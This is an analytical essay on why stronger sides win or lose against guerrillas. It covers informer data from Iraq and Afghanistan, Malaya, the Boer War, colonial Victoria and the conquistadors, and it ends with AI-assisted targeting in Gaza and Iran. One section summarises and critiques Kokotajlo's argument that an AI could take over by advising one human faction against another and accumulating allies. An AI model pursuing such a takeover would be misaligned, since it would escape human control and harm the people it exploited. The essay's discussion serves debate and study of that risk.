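Berman and colleagues tested this with data on American reconstruction spending in 104 Iraqi districts from 2004 to 2008. Districts that received more money had more violence, but mainly because commanders spent it in violent places. When the researchers looked at changes within each district, the relationship reversed. From 2007 on, an extra dollar per resident over six months was associated with about 1.6 fewer attacks per 100,000 people, compared with an average of 59. Projects costing under $50,000, which local commanders could handle with more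 freedom and local knowledge, were associated with a much larger drop in violence per dollar than larger projects.

Before 2007 the money had no detectable effect. That year American troops in Baghdad moved from large bases into more than 60 small outposts, and commanders elsewhere also put more soldiers on foot. Berman and colleagues think this helped the troops learn what people needed, which made the spending work better. But the same changes could have reduced violence directly. The study supports the theory, but it has no data on tips, which are the theory's most important step.

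Later studies did measure tips. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) used declassified weekly counts from 13 Iraqi provinces. Coalition forces received about 0.8 fewer tips in a province in the week after they killed a civilian there, and about 0.5 more after insurgents killed one. A typical province produced roughly 20 tips a week, so a single bad incident could make a noticeable difference. Informing was dangerous, since insurgents sometimes checked the call records on people's phones at roadblocks. They also targeted the national hotline, which, according to American military documents, received more than 5,000 calls a day, three quarters of them harassment or death threats.

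*Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations* (Wright, Condra and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 97,006 intelligence reports in Afghanistan, which came from hotlines, informers and chance conversations. Civilians reported more after insurgent attacks had hurt other civilians, and the reports led to more raids, arrests and weapons finds. Soldiers found and cleared about one extra roadside bomb for every 12 tips about bombs. Wright and colleagues could not get data on civilians harmed by government or foreign troops, so they could not test the other half of the theory, that such harm reduces reporting.

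These studies are good evidence that civilians' tips help armies in the field, but weaker evidence that tips decide wars, since the Afghan government and its allies received tens of thousands of tips and lost. The average Afghan district had about 64,000 people and produced one tip every two weeks.

### Can sensors replace willing people?

Armies can get information without willing informants. French paratroopers in Algiers got many suspects' names through torture. Guerrillas also have to move, buy supplies and talk to one another, which can leave traces that microphones, cameras and phone intercepts pick up. Armies now use AI to combine such traces into lists of targets.

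Guerrillas are hard to pick out because they are a small share of the population. Suppose a system watches a million people, of whom 1,000 are guerrillas, and it correctly flags 99 per cent of the guerrillas and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the civilians. It would flag 990 guerrillas and 9,990 civilians, so about ten in every eleven people flagged would be civilians.

guerrillas flagged = 0.99 × 1,000 = 990

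civilians flagged = 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

Only 9 per cent of the people on the list are guerrillas. That is below the 20 per cent threshold given by the earlier figures, so an army that killed everyone on the list would strengthen the insurgency. If the system wrongly flagged only one civilian in a thousand, about half the list would be guerrillas, and killing everyone on it would weaken the insurgency. Better analysis could therefore determine whether an army's attacks weaken or strengthen the insurgency, even if its weapons stayed the same.

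It is unclear how much of this improvement is possible without willing informers. The tip studies cannot settle the question, because Wright and colleagues' data leave out intercepted communications, which might have led soldiers to as many bombs or more. Research on mobile phones in Iraq, which Shaver and Shapiro cite, found that insurgent violence fell where coverage expanded. The researchers thought that phones made it safer to inform. But phones also make people easier to track, so sensors could also explain the drop in violence.

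Sensors are best at showing where people and vehicles are. Loyalty is harder to observe, especially in a part-time guerrilla who farms all week and keeps a rifle under the floor. A capable analyst might infer it from whom someone meets and when, but insurgents who know this can meet less often, leave their phones at home and send messages by hand. These precautions protect them, but a group that rarely communicates is slow to organise anything large. Some of the information an army needs may exist only in a few people's memories, and the army then has to persuade, pay or force one of them to talk.

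## When has the stronger or more advanced side won?

Stronger sides have often beaten guerrillas, sometimes without learning to tell them from civilians. Britain won in South Africa and Malaya largely by moving the people who fed the guerrillas into guarded camps. In south-eastern Australia, colonists killed or drove away most of the people whose land they wanted. By contrast, the Spanish expeditions that brought down the Aztec and Inca empires were tiny but had better weapons.

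### Malaya

Malaya was a British colony that depended on tin and rubber. Its population of about 4.5 million was roughly 49 per cent Malay, 38 per cent Chinese and 12 per cent Indian. In June 1948 communist guerrillas murdered three European rubber estate managers, and the colonial government declared a state of emergency that lasted twelve years. *The "Hearts and Minds" Fallacy* (Hazelton 2017) puts the guerrillas' army at 5,000 to 10,000 lightly armed fighters at its height. Most of them were Chinese, and they got food, money and news, partly by extortion, from poor Chinese miners and rubber tappers living in squatter camps at the edge of the jungle.

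The government had about 40,000 regular troops at the peak, tens of thousands of police, and a part-time home guard that grew to around 250,000. For the first two years it mostly tried to frighten the squatters by arresting people in large numbers, burning houses and deporting families to China. In December 1948 British soldiers shot 24 unarmed villagers at Batang Kali. The High Commissioner, Sir Henry Gurney, imposed collective punishment and destroyed several Chinese communities (U.S. Department of Defense, 2025).

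In 1950 a new Director of Operations, Lieutenant General Harold Briggs, set out to separate the guerrillas from the squatters. He linked district, state and federal officials in a single intelligence network and ordered the army to move the squatters into what the government called New Villages. Soldiers surrounded a settlement at dawn, rounded everyone up, burned the houses and slaughtered or drove off the animals. The New Villages had barbed wire and guards, who searched people's bodies twice a day. In some areas the government rationed rice and allowed shops to sell it only cooked, because cooked rice spoils too quickly in the heat to be stored for the guerrillas.

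By 1960 about half a million people had moved into 480 New Villages, according to BiblioAsia's *The Case of Tras New Village and the Assassination of Henry Gurney*. That was around a tenth of Malaya's population, according to the COTCA research project's *The Malayan Emergency*. Tan's history *Behind Barbed Wire*, which draws on villagers' memories, describes market gardeners, shopkeepers and rice farmers who had already lived through the Japanese occupation. Guerrillas ambushed and killed Gurney in October 1951, and the authorities sent the people of nearby Tras to a detention camp at Ipoh, where they composed a song about the misery of resettlement and the salted fish they had to eat. Across the colony, the government deported more than 30,000 people and held 34,000 without trial for over 28 days, according to the Belfer Center's *Why Good Governance Does Not Defeat Insurgencies*, a summary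 of Hazelton's research.

The guerrillas were still hard to find after resettlement. In 1952 soldiers spent about 7,000 man-hours on patrol for each insurgent they saw. At that rate, a patrol of twenty men, out for twelve hours a day, would have seen one about once a month. But hunger forced the guerrillas to leave the jungle for food or surrender. *Resettlement and Food Control in Malaya* (Sunderland, 1964) describes how hunger and military pressure together wore down their will to fight, and those who surrendered in 1954 mentioned food shortages. Insurgent incidents fell from an average of 507 a month in 1951 to 89 a month in 1954. By 1957 the government had killed, captured or accepted the surrender of 9,581 insurgents, and about 2,100 remained.

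The campaign was also cheap. Komer (1972), in *The Malayan Emergency in Retrospect*, put the cost at under $800 million over twelve years, most of it paid from Malaya's own tin and rubber revenues. Even allowing for inflation, that is at most about half what the United States spent just to set up its sensor barrier in Laos.

### How much did reform matter?

Soldiers and officials long remembered Malaya as a war that Britain won by treating people well. In this account, early brutality failed, and the government then won people over with services, land and a promise of independence. General Sir Gerald Templer, who took charge in 1952, made the phrase "hearts and minds" famous, and the American army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual used Malaya as a positive example. Historians have since given much of the credit to Gurney, Briggs and forced resettlement. *Debating the Malayan Emergency* calls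 the view that resettlement had turned the war by October 1951 a "new orthodoxy".

Hazelton goes further. Her book *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021) examines Malaya, Greece, the Philippines, Oman and El Salvador, five campaigns that people often hold up as proof that good government ends rebellions. She argues that governments won them by using force against civilians and by buying the cooperation of rival elites. In Hazelton's theory, a government needs to do the following:

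1. Give local leaders, warlords or defectors enough money, power or immunity to gain their fighters and their information.
2. Control civilians by force, so that food and recruits stop reaching the insurgents.
3. Attack the insurgents until they can no longer fight or no longer want to.

The elite bargain in Malaya began before the emergency. In 1946 Britain gave all residents equal rights, and Malay leaders objected because they feared Chinese domination. In 1948 Britain replaced this with an arrangement that protected the Malay sultans and limited other groups' votes. Chinese business leaders got official positions and a promise of more power later. Most of the resettled villagers got very little, and charities supplied much of what they did get. Hazelton finds no sign that the government became popular. In 1956 the director of operations reported, "In spite of the sullenly hostile population,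 we are making very good military progress."

This is convincing evidence that a government can win without being liked. Hazelton's timing is less convincing. She dates the defeat of the insurgency to 1949, before any services reached the villages, and the guerrillas' leader, Chin Peng, also placed the start of their decline in 1949–50. But her own figures show more than 500 incidents a month in 1951, the year the guerrillas killed the High Commissioner. Incidents fell steeply between 1951 and 1954. By then most of the squatters were living in fenced villages, but villages were also getting clinics and schools, and a 1952 law had made roughly half of Malaya's Chinese residents citizens. We can't tell from the dates alone which of these changes caused the fall.

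Fitzsimmons (2018), in *Response to Article Review 87*, also rejects the claims that the insurgents had lost by 1949 and that the government made no reforms. He thinks Malaya had so many advantages that nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them. The insurgents had no outside support and were geographically isolated, and the Korean War raised the price of tin and rubber in the most dangerous years. On independence, Hazelton replies that it was not a concession to the rebels, because Britain had been planning it since 1942. But a young man deciding whether to join them would have cared that independence was coming, whatever the reason. By 1957 the guerrillas were fighting a Malayan government and could no longer claim to be driving out the British.

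Oman fits Hazelton's theory better. In Dhofar province, British officers led the Sultan's forces against communist rebels from 1965 to 1975. They ringed the provincial capital with barbed wire, burned crops, made wells undrinkable and built a 35-mile mined barrier across the mountains. The Sultan refused political reform throughout the war, but he offered rebels an amnesty, and many who accepted joined militias that fought their former comrades. In El Salvador the government displaced hundreds of thousands of people and tortured and killed its opponents, but Hazelton found no similar bargain with rival elites. Brutality kept the Salvadoran government in power but did not defeat the rebels, and the war ended in a negotiated peace.

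The government survived in every case Hazelton studied, so the cases can show that success did not require broad reform, but not that coercion usually succeeds. France in Algeria and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan were at least as harsh, and lost. In Lyall's comparison of similar wars, dictatorships did not do detectably better than democracies, though they are usually freer to be harsh. Hazelton cites Russia's second war in Chechnya and Turkey's war with Kurdish rebels from 1984 to 1999 as successes without reform or restraint, though the Kurdish rebels took up arms again in 2004.

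Reform can also hurt insurgents in a war their side goes on to win. In 1970 South Vietnam began giving farmland to the tenants who worked it, including those who had sympathised with the Viet Cong. A former Communist Party member told the political scientist Jeffrey Race that the government's land reform proposals were one reason the guerrillas found it harder to get food, information and recruits. Fitzsimmons suggests that peasants cared less about how much aid they received than about who held land and power, which could explain why building many clinics and roads won little loyalty.

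### The second Boer War

The camps in Malaya had a much deadlier precedent in southern Africa. By the summer of 1900 the British army had beaten the regular forces of the two Boer republics and occupied both capitals. Thousands of Boers fought on in mounted bands called commandos. They were excellent riders and marksmen who knew the country well, and their families on the farms gave them food, fresh horses and news of British movements.

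The British burned about 30,000 Boer farmhouses, destroyed crops and livestock, and put the women and children in camps. They held Black Africans from the same districts in separate camps and used many of them as labourers. The army built some 8,000 small forts, or blockhouses, across the open grassland and joined them with thousands of miles of barbed wire. Columns of troops then swept the country, trying to pin the commandos against the wire.

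About 28,000 Boers died in the camps, some four fifths of them children. Most of the deaths were from measles, typhoid and dysentery, in crowded tents with poor food and dirty water. At least 14,000 Black Africans died in the other camps. Officials recorded their deaths less carefully, so the true figure is probably above 20,000. Far more Boer children died in the camps than Boer men in the fighting. Britain sent around 450,000 troops to the war over three years, against fewer than 90,000 Boers. About 22,000 of the British troops died, most of them from disease.

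In May 1902 the Boer leaders surrendered, though they still had about 20,000 men in the field. Several of them said they could not let their families go on dying. They also feared the growing number of Black Africans who had armed themselves. By then more than 5,000 Boers had joined the British side.

British voters knew about the camps. In 1901 the campaigner Emily Hobhouse published an account of them, and the leader of the opposition accused the government of "methods of barbarism". The outcry led officials to improve the camps, and death rates fell sharply, but the government kept fighting. A democracy in 1901 could therefore commit mass cruelty in a distant war and still win. Merom's argument is about more recent democracies, whose citizens may tolerate less cruelty.

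Britain also offered the Boer elite generous terms. It paid to rebuild farms, promised self-government, and agreed not to decide whether Black Africans could vote until the white population governed itself. In 1910 Louis Botha, who had commanded Boer forces, became the first prime minister of a united South Africa within the British Empire. Black Africans, who had no seat at the negotiations, bore much of the harm from this bargain. Hazelton limits her theory to wars after 1945, but Britain's combination of force against civilians and a bargain with their leaders is close to what she describes.

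### The Eumeralla Wars

The Gunditjmara people of south-western Victoria, Australia, got no such bargain. British whalers began settling on their coast in the early 1830s, and sheep farmers soon followed. In 1833 or 1834, whalers shot an unknown number of Gunditjmara, perhaps 60, in a dispute over a beached whale at a place now called the Convincing Ground. Fighting over the land lasted until about 1860 and was worst before 1845.

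The Gunditjmara had many of the advantages that supposedly protect a weak side. They were fighting for survival on home ground, which included old lava flows too rough for horses. They avoided open battle and attacked the colonists' livelihood by driving off or killing their livestock. In March 1842 colonists sent the authorities a list of recent losses at 25 farms. It recorded four deaths and more than 3,600 stolen sheep, some of which the owners had recovered.

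Colonists responded by killing Aboriginal people, often without trying to find out who had taken part in a raid. Armed parties of farmers and their employees shot whole camps. In 1840 a farm manager gave people bread laced with arsenic, and about 16 died. In February 1842 men attacked a sleeping family group at Lubra Creek and killed three women and a child. A fourth woman died later. The group had no stolen sheep. A jury acquitted the three men who stood trial. Aboriginal people could not give sworn evidence in the colony's courts, so colonists could usually kill people in front of their relatives without legal risk.

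Charles La Trobe, the official in charge of the district, condemned the Lubra Creek murders. He also sent mounted police against the Gunditjmara. From 1843 these included the Native Police, Aboriginal men from elsewhere who served under white officers. Their commander encouraged them to shoot rather than make arrests. The Native Police could track people through country where colonists lost them, so the terrain protected the Gunditjmara much less than before.

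About 80 colonists died in the wars. Some accounts put Gunditjmara deaths as high as 6,500, but this figure comes from an estimated fall in population from 7,000 to 442. It includes people who died of introduced diseases and of hunger after sheep ate their food plants. Nobody knows how many Gunditjmara the colonists killed, partly because the colonists had good reason not to record it. The government later moved survivors to reserves and missions.

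Colonists made disease deadlier by taking the land and keeping people from their food and water, which left the sick less able to recover. They also killed many of the healthy. They could do this because they wanted the land and did not need the Gunditjmara's obedience, and because their own numbers kept growing. By 1851 the colony had about 77,000 settlers and six million sheep.

About 80 colonists died in the Eumeralla Wars, so the conflict may fall below Lyall and Wilson's minimum of 100 casualties on each side. If it does, it is one of the victories missing from counts like theirs.

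### Small expeditions against large empires

In Malaya, South Africa and Australia, the winners could draw on an empire's money or a growing settler population, but the conquerors of the Aztecs and Incas began with a few hundred men. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a small force with a modest lead can take over a much larger society, based on their campaigns and those of a Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean.

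| Commander | European force | Target | Local help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons at first | Aztec Empire, several million people | 80,000–200,000 warriors at the final siege |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 men at first | Inca Empire, larger still | Inca generals and puppet rulers |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 men | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | Local rivals of the rulers he attacked |

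Cortés landed in Mexico without his superiors' permission and marched inland, fighting some peoples and allying with others who resented Aztec rule. In the capital, Tenochtitlan, he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. When the governor of Cuba sent a larger force to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The city then rose against the Spaniards, who lost hundreds of men escaping. They recovered in Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs. In 1521, about 1,000 Spaniards and a vast allied army returned and took the city after a long siege.

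Pizarro arrived in Peru as an Inca civil war was ending. The victor, Atahualpa, agreed to meet him, but the Spaniards ambushed and captured Atahualpa and killed thousands of his attendants. Pizarro used the emperor's authority for months before executing him, and then ruled through puppet emperors. One, Manco Inca, rebelled in 1536. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital, Cuzco.

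Afonso de Albuquerque seized and fortified ports to control the sea trade between Asia and Europe. He took Goa in India and Malacca in what is now Malaysia. In several battles, his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo attributes the Europeans' success to better technology and to what he calls strategic and diplomatic cunning. Their technology was not overwhelmingly better, since people could and did kill armoured Spaniards. He thinks the cunning came from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, while the Aztecs and Incas had never met anyone like them. He argues that equipment alone was not enough, because he doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons would have taken over Mexico.

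The essay responded to the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. Kokotajlo thinks these cases show that a small force can succeed with a tiny share of the world's resources, little initial information and serious internal quarrels. An AI might therefore not need miraculous weapons. It could advise one human faction against another and end up in charge of the winners. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings more allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to fight everyone at once.

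### Disputes about the conquistadors

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, which reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor. An epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir some years before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off the civil war. Barnett thought a society that has lost most of its people can no longer organise a defence, so we can learn little from its defeat about what a small lead in technology or strategy can achieve.

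Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories. He also offered a rough calculation. Suppose an expedition could defeat an empire 10,000 times its size, and that disease had removed 90 per cent of the empire's strength:

10,000 × (1 − 0.9) = 1,000

The expedition would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times its size. Barnett replied that strength falls by much more than population, because the deaths break the chain of command. Kokotajlo at first partly conceded and added a caveat to the essay, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." After reading what he called "three giant history books", he withdrew the caveat and said that his original claims had been correct.

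The chronology partly supports him for Mexico. Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala and entered Tenochtitlan before smallpox arrived, but he had not conquered anything he could hold, and the Aztecs had driven him out by the time the epidemic reached them. The caveat seems right for Peru, because Pizarro arrived in the aftermath of an epidemic and a civil war.

The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), gives most weight to disease and divisions among native peoples, and also stresses steel weapons, especially swords. He rejects the idea that Cortés was a genius, because taking a ruler hostage and recruiting local allies were routine among Spanish conquerors. This fits Kokotajlo's point about experience. Restall is much more doubtful about cunning. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), he argues that Cortés invented or exaggerated his control over the emperor,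 and that for months the Spaniards were more like Moctezuma's guests. If so, one of the most striking examples of Spanish diplomacy comes from a letter Cortés wrote to his king to justify an illegal expedition.

The allies also had aims of their own. For the Tlaxcalans, the war was a chance to destroy an old enemy, and they kept valuable privileges under Spanish rule. By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan, or even less. The two sides were of broadly similar size, so a large coalition that included a few Spaniards beat a large empire. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk added that the Spanish left most local power structures in place for years and governed through them. Unusually, the Spaniards ended up ruling their allies as well. Repeated epidemics helped, because they killed the allies too while more Spaniards kept arriving.

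Kokotajlo may also understate how much technology mattered. The military historian John Guilmartin thought that horses, steel and disciplined formations gave the Spanish a decisive advantage in open battle against the Incas, whose weapons of stone, bronze and wood rarely killed an armoured man. Kokotajlo points out that many Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armour for Aztec quilted cotton, and that the Aztecs nearly destroyed them more than once. Both accounts can be right, because an army can win most battles by a wide margin and still lose badly when it is trapped in a city. At sea, the Portuguese had ships built to carry heavy guns, and few vessels in the Indian Ocean could resist them.

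Kokotajlo denies picking only successful cases. He says he started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a similar conqueror from the same time and region, and quickly found Albuquerque. This is better than searching all of history, but someone who looks for successful conquerors will find them and won't count the failures. When a listener asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas and mostly starved.

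Local people defeated some expeditions. In 1517 the Maya killed about half of a Spanish party of roughly 110 on the coast of Yucatán, two years before Cortés landed. The Portuguese under Albuquerque failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no capital or emperor, held most of their territory against the Spanish and kept it until long after Spain had lost its empire. The last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. The Spanish did best against centralised empires, where they could capture a ruler and take over an existing system of tribute and labour. They often needed generations to conquer dispersed peoples who had no single ruler.

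These cases show that a small group can gain control of a much larger society, and can start by joining a local conflict. They do not support Kokotajlo's stronger suggestion that a modest lead is enough by itself. In the Americas, the invaders' lead in battle was probably large and disease helped them. In the Indian Ocean, Albuquerque took ports but did not overthrow the empires behind them.

### What separates the victories from the defeats

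| War | Who supported the resistance | Outside help | What the stronger side did to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaya | Part of a minority | Almost none | Moved about 500,000 people |
| Boer War | Most Boers in two small republics | Very little | Burned farms and held families in camps |
| Eumeralla Wars | A people of perhaps 7,000 | None | Killed or displaced nearly all of them |
| Vietnam | Much of the rural population | Soviet and Chinese weapons, and North Vietnam's army | Bombed villages and moved many villagers |
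| Algeria | Most of the Muslim majority | Arms and bases abroad until France sealed the border | Moved about two million people |

The rebels were cut off from outside help in all three victories, which helps explain why food control worked so well in Malaya. But isolating the rebels was not enough for France to win in Algeria. The share of the population that supports the rebels seems to matter more. A state can put a tenth of a country behind wire while the other nine tenths run the economy and staff the police, but it cannot easily do this when most of the country sympathises with the rebels.

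In 1962 President Diem's government in South Vietnam began moving peasants into fortified settlements called strategic hamlets, with advice from Robert Thompson, a British official who had helped run the campaign in Malaya. The programme collapsed within two years. The government built hamlets faster than it could defend them, and many of the residents were related to the guerrillas. In Malaya most of the resettled squatters were Chinese and most police were Malay, which made it harder for the guerrillas to infiltrate the forces guarding the settlements.

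The winners also had local partners with their own reasons to fight. Malay leaders feared rule by Chinese communists, and the Tlaxcalans had hated the Aztecs for generations. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the United States had far more local troops on its side than Cortés had, but many of them had little reason to keep fighting without American support.

Finally, the winners either stayed for good or could leave and still get what they wanted. Settlers in Victoria and Spaniards in Mexico made their homes on the land they had taken, so their opponents could not outlast them. Britain left Malaya, but it no longer wanted to keep the colony, only to stop communists from taking power there, and most Malayans could accept that aim. France moved four times as many villagers in Algeria as Britain did in Malaya, but it was trying to stay in a country where most people wanted it to leave.

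## Has AI helped the stronger side in recent wars?

AI has helped Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran to find targets much faster, and both have destroyed a great deal. By early December 2026, neither had achieved the political result it wanted. Hamas still had weapons and controlled part of Gaza, and Iran was still attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

### AI targeting in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. The attackers took about 250 hostages. Israel set out to destroy Hamas's ability to fight and govern, and to free the hostages.

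Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli army used in the war. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and tunnels to attack. Lavender scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Where's Daddy? alerts operators when a marked person's phone reaches a particular place, often the family home. The fourth tool used signals from more than a million phones to estimate how many people had left each of 620 blocks.

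Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, works roughly as follows:

1. Analysts give the program data on people they already suspect of belonging to an armed group.
2. It looks for features these people share, such as their contacts and chat groups, or how often they change phones.
3. It scores the rest of the population by how closely they match.
4. Officers choose the score above which someone becomes a possible target.

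The method depends on the first list being right and on civilians behaving differently from fighters. But families who flee their homes in a war also change addresses and phones.

The Belgian research institute GRIP (2025) reports that Habsora can generate up to 100 targets a day, while human analysts used to find about 50 a year. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, gave these figures when describing 11 days of fighting in 2021, so the 730-fold increase they imply compares the rate during a war with the rate in ordinary years. He also said that the army attacked only half of the targets.

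The number of strikes rose much less. The army said it hit about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or more than 400 a day. In 2014 it hit between 5,000 and 6,000 in 51 days, or about 100 a day. AI can't explain all of this roughly fourfold increase, because Israel had much larger aims in 2023 and accepted more civilian deaths.

### How often was Lavender wrong?

The best-known figures on errors come from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham of *+972 Magazine*. In his investigation, excerpted by Longreads (2024), one officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the account, the list had as many as 37,000 names at one point.

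The IDF (2024), Israel's army, rejects this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that being in it is not enough to make someone a target. Under its rules, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, another officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it followed these rules.

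The 10 per cent figure is also easy to misread. Gaza has roughly a million adults. If Lavender wrongly flagged 10 per cent of all civilian adults, it would have produced about 100,000 false names, far more than the whole list. The figure must therefore mean something closer to the share of listed people who did not belong there:

0.10 × 37,000 = 3,700 people

If the officers' figure is right, a list that was 90 per cent correct would be remarkably accurate by the standards of earlier counterinsurgency. But strikes on correctly identified fighters can still kill the people near them. Suppose an army attacks 100 listed people at home, and each strike also kills four relatives or neighbours. Of the 500 dead, only 90, or 18 per cent, are fighters. Under the illustrative recruitment figures used earlier, that share is slightly too low to shrink an insurgency.

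The Israeli army told The Washington Post that its AI tools had reduced harm to civilians. A critic quoted in the Post's report, which the NZ Herald carried, argued that faster targeting, doubtful accuracy and a greater tolerance for civilian deaths had together raised the death toll. Both could be partly right, since a tool might make each strike more accurate while enabling many more strikes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the army had a process for correcting Lavender's model while it was in use. A more capable system might learn from its mistakes, but only if someone told it which of the people killed were civilians.

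### What happened to Hamas

Israel killed many thousands of Hamas's fighters and most of its senior leaders, including Yahya Sinwar, who had planned the 7 October attack. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinian deaths by October 2025, without separating fighters from civilians. In January 2025 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, said Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. Most of the hostages who returned alive came home under ceasefire deals, and Israeli troops rescued only eight.

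President Trump's plan of September 2025 stopped the major fighting. It also required Hamas to disarm, Israeli troops to withdraw and reconstruction to begin, but on 29 November 2026 Reuters' *Israel approves limited International Stabilization Force mission to enter Gaza* (2026) described those parts as effectively stalled. In July Hamas had agreed to a disarmament plan with the Board of Peace, the international body Trump set up to oversee the ceasefire. Disarmament was to start only after a two-week ceasefire, which Israel had refused, according to Ravid's *Under pressure from U.S., Israel approves Gaza peace force deployment* (2026). Israel was carrying out daily strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Hamas was rearming.

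Hamas repeated its commitment to the plan on 30 November, according to DeCamp (2026), writing for the campaigning site Antiwar.com (*Hamas Says It's Committed to US-Backed Disarmament Proposal*). Israeli media reported that Israel was still keeping out the Palestinian committee meant to take over the government. A boundary called the Yellow Line still separated Israeli-held from Hamas-held areas (Hürriyet Daily News, *Israel approves initial deployment of Gaza stabilization force*). In June, an unnamed source told The Jerusalem Post that Hamas controlled less of Gaza than before (*When will Hamas disarm under Gaza peace plan?*).

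Hamas is much weaker than it was in 2023, but it has survived. Israel had unusual advantages. Gaza is about 25 miles long, Israel restricted almost everything that entered it, and Israeli intelligence had watched its people for years. Even so, Hamas could hide in hundreds of miles of tunnels, where phone tracking and aerial cameras were of little use. Its survival is good evidence that better targeting does not quickly eliminate a hidden enemy. How much AI contributed is less clear, because nobody can say how Israel's bombing, siege and ground invasion would have gone without AI.

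### AI targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American military chose many of its targets with the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other intelligence on a single map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as would have been possible before.

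Project Maven's computer-vision programs mark possible targets in images and video, and people check the labels. Maven then compares the available aircraft and weapons, and an officer can order a strike from the same screen. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

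Anthropic's Claude provided Maven's language abilities. Claude and Maven together suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and an order of priority, according to a Washington Post report that The Decoder summarises. It is not clear how many of these targets planners would have found anyway, since many military bases and radar sites stay in one place and the United States had studied Iran for decades.

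The White House said that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war on Iran, or about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) lists more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets among them. The opening attacks also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders. The Financial Times reported that Israeli intelligence had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier to track Khamenei's guards, and had learned where they parked and lived and when they worked.

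On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and a preliminary American assessment found that intelligence maps had never shown its conversion to a school. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Both could have contributed, because fast software can add a target based on outdated information and leave people less time to notice the mistake. Human Rights Watch found Israeli planning data for Gaza that matched a ten-year-old census.

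### Iran's answer

Iran could not match American air power, but it used missiles, drones and mines to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. Traffic fell sharply. On 13 April the United States began blockading Iranian ports. An interim deal took effect on 18 June, and The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026) reported that day that tankers were moving through the strait again. The United States reimposed its blockade in mid-July after Iran attacked more ships, according to Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran's attacks on ships* (2026).

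The attacks increased in the autumn, months after the heaviest American bombing. ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026) reported in November that a British naval reporting centre had recorded 53 incidents from March to September and 31 in October. By then smaller tankers were crossing with their tracking systems off and transferring their oil to larger ships on the other side. Iran responded by making this route more dangerous. An apparently Iranian drone hit a supertanker that had been idle for nearly five months and was not trying to cross.

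Iran can keep many ships away with a few successful strikes, because shipowners, insurers and crews may decide that even a small chance of an attack is too high. The United States has to protect the whole route because Iran can choose where to strike.

Iran is not clearly winning, however. World oil prices were falling as Gulf exports recovered, and experts thought Iran was losing its leverage, according to *Iranian attacks in the Strait of Hormuz are at the highest levels*, a CNN report published by KSL on 22 November 2026. The shipping analysts Kpler had warned in late October that Iran's oil revenue could fall to zero by mid-December. Trump said the United States did not "need a deal".

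On 4 December, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Iran still had seven conditions for reopening the strait and would accept no exceptions. The United States said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships carrying two billion barrels of oil out of the Gulf in recent months. It had also destroyed two Iranian sea drones that were laying mines, one on 29 November and one on 3 December. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes.

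### Is Iran another Vietnam?

In a column on 1 April, when the war was a month old, Feffer compared Iran with Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. He argued that Iran had used simple tactics and its location to deny Trump a quick victory. He thought American troops could probably seize Kharg Island, which handles 90 per cent of Iran's crude exports, but would struggle to hold it under constant attack.

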